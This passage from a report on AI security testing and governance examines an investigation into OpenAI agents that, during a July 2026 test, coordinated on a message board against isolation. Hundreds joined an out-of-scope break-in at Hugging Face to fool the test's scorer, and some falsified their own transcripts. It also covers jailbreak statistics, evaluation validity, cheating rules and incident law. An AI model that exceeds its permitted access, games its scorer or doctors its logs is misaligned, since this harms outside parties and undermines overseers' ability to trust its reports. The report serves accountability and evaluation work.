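The investigators' access improved a great deal over time. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts it had selected. It then supplied about 200 more and, late on the last day, the full set of message-board entries. The investigators submitted a draft saying they could not draw confident conclusions. When they proposed a way to get more complete records, OpenAI replied that this would take much more time and chose to go ahead with the records they had, as long as the report stated the limits.

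On the second visit, they took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Their results suggested that OpenAI's selection covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the selection covered about 30%. It then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could inspect. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July.

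With the fuller records, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Their report would have missed this if they had stopped after the first visit. At least 7% of the transcripts showed signs of falsification. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could and found several errors, including a chart that left out a large amount of data. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was analysing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive.

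GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it lied to them. The reviewers were independent of OpenAI's managers, but their main tool had much in common with the agents under investigation. It would have been useful to have another developer's model read the records too, although OpenAI might have objected to sending them to a competitor.

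The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined mainly because they thought it would help the group fool the test's scorer. The test also contributed, because roughly 30% to 40% of its targets had no solution by the permitted route. The investigators describe these findings as preliminary.

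They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigators examined the agents but not the company, which is the most important omission for accountability. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June and the restart on 7 July both fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions concerned them. Public information about those decisions therefore still comes mostly from OpenAI, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

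### How independent was it?

Critics say no other industry would call such an investigation independent. Air accident investigators, for example, don't rely on an airline's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates, could remove passages and can choose whom to invite next time, yet it gets credit for submitting to outside review.

Wijk and colleagues answer some of this in the report. They state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions beyond what they note, and that they stand by those conclusions. To OpenAI's credit, it also confirmed that its first selection of records was inadequate and provided better ones, although that meant more scrutiny and more work.

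But the investigators also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried a harsh experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. A ban on fees would not remove this pressure, because it came from the risk of losing future access.

The reviewers' statement about redactions doesn't show that the scope of their review was adequate either. They can honestly report that nothing important to their conclusions was redacted even if they were unable to ask the most important question.

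In a discussion of an earlier report, Lucas Sato of METR defended company review as reasonable for a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That seems right, since a developer has legitimate secrets and METR might otherwise get no access at all. But his defence also implies that a board needs something stronger. One solution is for the reviewers to write a complete version that goes straight to the board's committee and a redacted one for the public. Management could then protect trade secrets without deciding what the directors read.

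Before the investigation began, METR published a more ambitious proposal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, so the problem extended beyond OpenAI.

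METR wants the researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind. The investigators had the interviews and, by the end, most of the records, but they didn't have the main model or the training data. They could therefore describe what the agents did better than they could explain why the agents were disposed to do it. This gap matters because OpenAI has since retrained and replaced its models, and a remedy that doesn't address the cause may only hide the behaviour until the next incident.

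### Inside knowledge and outside distance

Outsiders make mistakes that an employee might not. Wijk and colleagues mistook the name of an important agent for a stage in the agents' project and discovered the error only on their third visit. They also needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the records.

Insiders know the system but have jobs and working relationships to protect. Their familiarity can also limit what they look for. In an interview with Ren and colleagues, one university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws that follow from the training, and become less creative. At OpenAI, the outsiders were the first to find evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing from the records.

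METR's other work also suggests that outsiders do better with deep access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, METR was describing its own work to its supporters, and firmer conclusions are not necessarily more accurate.

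On balance, the evidence favours a permanent internal team that can take its findings to the board, joined by outside reviewers for the most dangerous tests and the most serious incidents. The reviewers should work from the same records as the internal team and choose some of the questions themselves. Co-sourced internal audit comes close to this arrangement if the outside specialists can also go to the board when they disagree with the company's auditors.

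That evidence is fairly weak. It consists mainly of one small interview study, one investigation whose authors assessed their own limits, and guidance drawn from supervisors' experience with banks. The case for internal audit at developers rests on analogy with other industries. None of these sources compares similar programmes with and without outside reviewers. A developer could run such a comparison by giving records of a past test containing known problems to an inside team, an outside team and a mixed team. It could then count how many problems each team found and how many reached the board in a form that directors understood.

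Whichever mixture a company chooses, it should agree the terms before an incident. Afterwards, the company has the most to hide and the reviewers have to accept whatever access it offers. The retailer could give its outside firm a three-year contract that the head of customer service can't cancel, one day in each test to attack whatever it likes within the authorisation boundary, and the phone number of the risk committee's chair.

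## Validation: checking that the tests can be trusted

A tester with a secure contract and direct access to the committee chair can still run a bad test. *Validation* means checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure and that people can trust its results. It matters most when testers find nothing, because a risk committee can easily mistake a lack of findings for safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

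A reviewer needs to check whether the test measures the stated risk, whether repeating it would give the same result, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the records are intact. Failing even one of these checks can make a test worthless.

### A failure of each kind

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reread 160 prompts that an earlier team had written to test whether models would break their providers' rules. One prompt classed as harmful was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten prompts about political activity, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier team had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models and presented this as a failure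 of the company's safeguards, but a model could have earned most of that score by answering requests that didn't clearly break the policy.

A test can also measure a real property but be labelled as a test of a different one. Anthropic separates a model's capabilities from its propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A cyber range measures capability, so a score there doesn't show whether the model would attack a stranger's server unprompted, as happened in the summer of 2026.

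In official documents, a result has *internal validity* if it comes from the cause the evaluator has in mind and not from a bug or a shortcut. It has *external validity* if it carries over from test conditions to real ones. The EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate both, along with reproducibility. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes this requirement in a footnote to *Best Practice*, the guidance that government AI institutes completed in July 2026.

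Impossible tasks damage a test's internal validity. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* (2024) advised evaluators to ensure that every task has a known solution and, preferably, no easier one. Many targets in OpenAI's July 2026 test could not be solved by the permitted route. A model could succeed at those targets only by breaking the rules, so failing at them was not evidence about its skill.

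The check on repeats failed at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within NIST. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. An online model may be able to look up the answer, so two evaluators could have reported different scores for the same model without either making an error. CAISI found no clear preferred setting in the test's documentation and worked out the difference from transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

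Identical settings don't guarantee identical results. The institutes' network warns that a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it.

Testing with too little effort can miss most of what a model will do. In one study, researchers put each of their 160 prompts once to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and it complied with 31% of them. When Chouldechova and colleagues later put the same prompts to the model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more varied, it complied at least once with 83%. The two teams used different judging software, and many of the prompts were harmless, so neither figure measures danger. But a tester who tried each prompt only once would have missed more than half of those that could get through. The best of 17 jailbreak techniques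 in the first study reached 88%, not much more than the 83% reached by repeating the prompts.

A test's records can be unreliable even if the test itself was good. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. An obvious precaution is to write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. The Network also recommends keeping the automated scorer's log alongside the model's.

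Complete logs can help people reassess a result much later. After someone discovered that models could exploit the version history of projects in SWE-bench, outsiders checked the public logs to see how much the loophole had affected the rankings. Few evaluators study their logs this closely. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes this to the time and money that log analysis takes, and adds that "there is too little accountability for skipping it".

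### What 300 clean runs prove

The retailer's security chief asked for 300 runs of the refund attack because, if all 300 fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a value of p very close to 3/n, which for 300 runs is 3/300, or 1%.

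A clean result is therefore compatible with an attack success rate of nearly 1%, which is high if an attacker can keep trying. At a 1% rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need a rate of about one in 2,000, and it would need about 5,800 clean runs to demonstrate that rate.

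The refund agent failed 2 of its 300 runs. If that is its true failure rate, someone who files 100 false returns has about a 49% chance of at least one payment. The committee was therefore right to cap total daily refunds. The cap limits the loss however many attempts succeed, which a more precise measurement would not do.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are in practice. If the testers ran one wording of the note 300 times, they learned little about any other wording. If they ran 30 wordings ten times each, and each wording works either nearly always or nearly never, they have closer to 30 observations than 300, and the upper bound is nearer 10%.

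Adaptive attackers violate the assumption in another way. They read each refusal, change the note and try again, so their later attempts are better. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 83%, compared with 40% if the rate had stayed at 1%. How fast real attackers learn is unknown, and testing with a fixed list of attacks can't measure it. Testers also need time to adapt their attacks, and their report should show how success changed with the number of attempts.

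An average success rate also doesn't show how the chance of success varies between prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's replies more random, the success rate on a single attempt stayed at around 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the success rate within 49 attempts rose. Many prompts had become less likely to work, but others had gone from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

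Better statistics can help with part of this, although they can't account for an attack that nobody tried. In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, which recommends generalised linear mixed models, statistical models that can allow for some questions being harder than others. NIST tried them on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

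### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. They also point out that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

In one study, a new method of getting around a model's safeguards scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The researchers collected 392 replies to each prompt with the new method and used software to pick the most promising, but they collected only one reply per prompt with the older method. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

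The *judge*, which is whoever or whatever decides that an attack has worked, can distort the comparison too. It is often another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about both:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
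| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The second system looks considerably less safe, but the two differ only in the errors the judge makes about them. This happened with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with a distinctive but harmless way of responding. Two kinds of judge often mistook its harmless responses for harmful behaviour, which they rarely did with other models.

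A company can correct for this if people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each system. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between the recognition rate and the false-alarm rate. For the second system, that is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), which gives the true rate of 50%.

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting how well its verdicts agree with those of people or other judges. They tend to use a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.61 counts as "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that this scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation. The paper also models how weaknesses compound when a result depends on three components. In this model, the result's overall validity can't exceed the product of the components' validities, so if each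 is 90% valid, the result is at most 73% valid.

Attack success rates are still useful within one programme. A company that keeps the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge the same, and checks the judge on every version, can reasonably use the rates to ask whether its agent improved between February and March. It shouldn't compare its rate with a competitor's. Some findings don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", and the first £400 refund was enough to show that the retailer had a problem.

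### Planting flaws to check the testers

The committee needs to know how many flaws a test team missed, as well as which ones it found. One way to estimate the number missed is to plant some flaws beforehand and count how many of them the team finds. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose someone outside the team plants 20 flaws in a copy of the retailer's system. The team finds 14 of them, which is 70%, and also finds 35 flaws that nobody planted. If it found 70% of the unplanted flaws too, there are 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50 of them, and it missed 15.

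The estimate holds only if the planted flaws are as easy to find as the real ones. They may well be easier, because people plant the kinds of flaw they already know about. If the team finds real flaws at only half the rate it finds planted ones, the 35 it found are 35% of a total of 100, and 65 are still in the system. Twenty planted flaws is also a small sample. By chance alone, a team that finds 14 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so it could have missed between roughly 5 and 42 real flaws.

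The method gives a more reliable estimate for the software around an AI model than for the model itself. An engineer can easily plant a software flaw, for example by removing the refund tool's £100 limit, but it is much harder to plant a new weakness in the model's behaviour that resembles the ones it already has. Counting flaws is also awkward, because 50 wordings that exploit the same weakness could be one flaw or 50. Whoever plants the flaws and the testers have to count in the same way.

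Testers who know how many flaws were planted may stop looking once they have found that many, so the company shouldn't tell them the number. Testers may also learn to recognise the style of the person who plants the flaws. Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted flaws and confirm before launch that the engineers have removed them all, since any left in the system would be real vulnerabilities.

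Planting may work better as a check on log review. A programme could mix 20 doctored transcripts into a batch of 1,000 and count how many the human or AI reviewers catch. It can base them on real incidents so that they resemble the cases it most needs to catch.

### What current guidance asks evaluators to write down

NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that shared practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft's first two practices are to define the evaluation's objectives and to choose benchmarks that meet them. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. That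 would suit security testing, where an agent that refuses a fraudulent payment 99 times but makes it on the hundredth has a high average score despite a serious failure.

CAISI's advice on cheating, from late 2025, grew partly out of its own mistakes. In one hacking test, it had told models not to look up details about the weakness they were to exploit. This left unclear whether they could download and read the program's source code, as human researchers normally would. If some models ignore an unclear rule and others obey it, the test partly measures obedience. CAISI's new prompt allows the source code but forbids published analyses and attack code. CAISI recommends that evaluators state only the rules they intend to enforce, and that they discard rule-breaking runs or count them as failures.

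CAISI has several AI models read the transcripts to find those runs. It found that starting with models that flagged too much, and having people check the results, reduced the risk of missing a kind of cheating altogether. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task.

CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved sites. These restrictions are meant to prevent cheating, and evaluators shouldn't rely on them for containment. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be limited to fetching packages, but they broke into Hugging Face.

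The Network's guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and its most useful instruction is to keep the final test separate. Evaluators adjust prompts and settings to see a model at its best. If they do this on the same questions they report, the score can be misleadingly high, and the Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration and 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final evaluation. The same principle applies to repairs. If the retailer's engineers adjust the agent until it resists 50 known notes, they can tell whether it has improved only by testing it on notes they have never seen.

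The Network also wants evaluators to report any sign that a model suspected it was in a test, because it might behave differently in real use. A model may suspect this without writing it down, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure that.

A research proposal, *Audit Cards* (2025), covers the circumstances of an evaluation. The table shows what an organisation would need to record under each.

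| Guidance | Kind of test | What to document |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | The objective, and how each benchmark serves it |
| CAISI on cheating | Tests of agents | The rules in the prompt, internet access, and how reviewers read the transcripts |
| The Network | Automated tests by outside evaluators | What the test measures and leaves out; settings tried and rejected; whether safeguards were on, and why; the model version and host; full logs; the margin of error |
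| *Audit Cards* | Any evaluation | Who the evaluators are, the scope, the methods, their access and resources, how they protected the process, and who reviewed it |

The official guidance has a large gap for security testing programmes. The Network's guidance excludes red teaming and doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. The Network also says that agent tests raise further problems that other documents treat in more depth. AISI says that the Network will turn to agents next. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a more flexible draft that NIST published in August 2026, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, including assessments of agents.

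A body called Evals-Consensus used a public consultation and the Delphi method to develop guidance on how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations and how to report their results. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of one another's views between rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as the first consensus guidance in the field, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement in support. Agreement among experts makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't prove that the practices catch more flaws.

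Security testers also can't publish everything they document. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material, such as cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The risk committee and the reviewers still need access to the withheld material, because they can't otherwise check the result.

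### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without making them safer. In the title of a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer and colleagues raised the possibility that red teaming fits this description. Majumdar and colleagues cite the paper for the complaint that the field had no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red teaming, which led to concern that some of it was for show. At that time, a developer could have invited a few dozen people to attack a chatbot for a weekend and announced that it had red-teamed the model without breaking any accepted standard.

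Part of the response has been to improve reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. All three reports could be improved, though each contained useful details that the other two lacked. *Audit Cards* looked at evaluation reports more generally and found bigger omissions. Most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

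Researchers have also become more specific about what makes a test valid. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives eight recommendations for benchmarks, including defining what is to be measured, measuring only that, and analysing errors. CAISI and the Network have since turned similar ideas into practical instructions.

But most of this work concerns fixed tests with automatic scoring, and the original complaint was about red teaming, where people improvise. A company can still choose its own testers, decide what they test and when they stop, and publish only a summary. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that developers ask the public to trust their benchmark results without evidence, and that they should release the logs by default, with controlled access where necessary. Releasing the logs would answer the complaint better than another reporting template,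 although developers are likely to object on grounds of trade secrets and privacy.

The most convincing evidence that testing isn't theatre is a decision that a test changed, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI summarises advice from INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, to settle first what decision the work will inform and what results would change the next step. If a company can't name any result that would delay its launch, its testing is probably theatre, however good its statistics are.

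### Who approves the method, and when to review it

The test lead should write the method but shouldn't approve it alone, because the same person chooses the attacks and is responsible for the results. The system owner is also a poor choice of approver, because they have an interest in an easy test. At the retailer, the risk office is the natural approver because it already reviews the test method under Measure 2.13 of NIST's framework. The office needs at least one person who understands why 300 clean runs may amount to only 30 observations, and should borrow a statistician if it has no such person. For a capability evaluation with the safeguards off, the executive responsible for the programme should also approve the method, after an outside specialist has reviewed it.

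They should sign the method before the test begins. The Network describes *preregistration* as best practice, by which it means reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator starts setting up the model. The signed method should set the attacks, the number of runs, the judge, the stopping point and the result that would change the decision.

This signature does not replace permission to run the test, which the retailer's security chief gives. Both are needed because a safe test may not measure anything useful, and good design does not guarantee that outsiders will be safe.

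A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for a product that changes slowly. Developers of frontier models should review their methods with every new model, because a test can stop being informative within months. Some events should trigger an early review of any method:

- The model, its tools or its safeguards change, or the hosting company alters how it serves the model.
- Nearly every version scores close to the top or the bottom, so the test no longer separates them.
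- An incident, a customer or an outside researcher reveals a flaw that the tests missed.
- People who check the judge's verdicts disagree with it more often than the method allows.
- Reviewers find cheating, gaps in the logs or signs that the model knew it was in a test.
- The team starts to miss planted flaws that it would once have found.

The risk office should also have a deadline, perhaps a week, for deciding whether earlier results from the same method are still valid. The committee may have approved a product based on those results, and customers may already be using it.

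## Duties to regulators, courts and people outside

The retailer's customers can't make its risk office meet a deadline, and neither can an outsider whose server a test has reached, so both depend on the law. The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that turn parts of the voluntary frameworks into duties for developers of the most capable AI models. But legislators wrote these laws mainly to address released models and large disasters, while the incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests and caused no known injuries.

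### Europe's duty to test

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

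A developer that sells such a model in Europe therefore can't skip red teaming, though it could under NIST's framework. Article 55 doesn't settle who should do the testing or how much is enough, but the Code of Practice fills in some of this. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as their own staff. They don't need the outsiders if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. They can also go without if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but then they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Under the Code's guidance, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, from design to analysis. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set, though some of the design work presumably came earlier.

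The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by about 25 July, though it is less clear that OpenAI had to file one. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and about 95% of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype.

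These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. A company can legally ignore the Code, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

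### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these frameworks. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

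Once a company publishes its framework, the state can hold the company to it. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A law that holds developers to their frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break.

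Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. This is probably because of how the law defines such incidents. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat the case as evidence that information-sharing rules need to improve.

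SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical incidents, a group that would include many members of an internal red team. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The protection covers only a developer's own employees, so an engineer at a testing contractor who noticed an open network connection would have to rely on more general employment law.

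New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report, much less time than in California. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The Act adds no whistleblower protection comparable to SB 53's. Because its definitions resemble California's, a break-in without injuries could fall outside it too.

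Federal pre-emption could override either law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress to pass a statute or a court to find a conflict with federal law. California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026, and OpenAI wanted the law expanded.

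That month, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would have developers watch for models that might get past an outsider's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Read literally, the "and" requires both, so the proposal might not cover Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts and that none of them triggered SB 53.

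KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact. Wiener and Bores know these laws well, and they were again asking companies for voluntary promises.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

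On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither written for AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

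Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Nobody has proved this in court. OpenAI's own reports already confirm part of the story, and the rest is in dispute:

| Subject | What Bonta alleges | What OpenAI has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks | Staff noticed unauthorised internet access in May and traced an alert to the test on 27 June | Whether a careful developer would have stopped the test |
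| Discovery | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it | Its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the day before the companies compared evidence | When OpenAI knew enough to act |
| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and disclosed 27 cases | According to Bonta, OpenAI gave his office the higher figure | What each count includes |
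| Promises | OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and isolation | It had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on other work | Whether its statements were likely to deceive |
| Co-operation | OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation | It has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office | Whether its answers satisfied the subpoena |

How damning the gap between 80 and 27 is depends on what counts as a "loss of control". The term could cover an agent that broke into a database or one that opened a forbidden web page and did nothing there. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so his office may not know how serious the undisclosed ones were. OpenAI could also have kept quiet about dozens of cases without deceiving anybody, unless it had a duty to disclose them or its public statements implied that the list was complete.

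The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication instead, which could produce a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it runs its tests would probably matter more than the money.

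OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The longer statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) lists OpenAI's technical report, a separate independent report, notice to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. The independent report won't help the court much in deciding whether OpenAI took enough care, because the company's safeguards were outside its scope.

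Four nonprofit organisations had sued four days earlier. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to halt further development, a much bigger request than Bonta's.

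### Foreseeability and care

Although neither of Bonta's grounds is negligence, the usual claim when carelessness injures someone, a court would have to consider much the same questions. For a public nuisance, California judges ask whether the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and in a 2017 case about lead paint an appeal court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard they helped to create. The state must also show that the right violated belongs to the public. Hugging Face's servers are private property, so Bonta argues more broadly that OpenAI's tests endanger anybody who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

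How foreseeable the attack was depends on how precisely one describes it. In May 2026 hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise their own attack on Hugging Face, but it was much easier to predict that an unfiltered model, told to hack, might attack something outside its test. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the state. They also generally treat a company as knowing what its staff learn at work, so OpenAI may be treated as having known about the message board its on-call staff saw on 27 June, even though its leaders had never heard of it.

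Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that the more often such breaches happen, the easier it becomes to call them foreseeable. A developer whose model escapes in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

Whether a developer was careless depends on which precautions were worth taking. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving the precaution out is careless if B is less than P × L. Suppose live supervision of a test costs $20,000 and prevents a 1% chance of a $5 million loss to outsiders. The expected loss is $50,000, so the developer should pay for the supervision. Nobody knows the true values for OpenAI's test, but the alert of 27 June raised P sharply, while the burden of pausing one run would still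 have been small.

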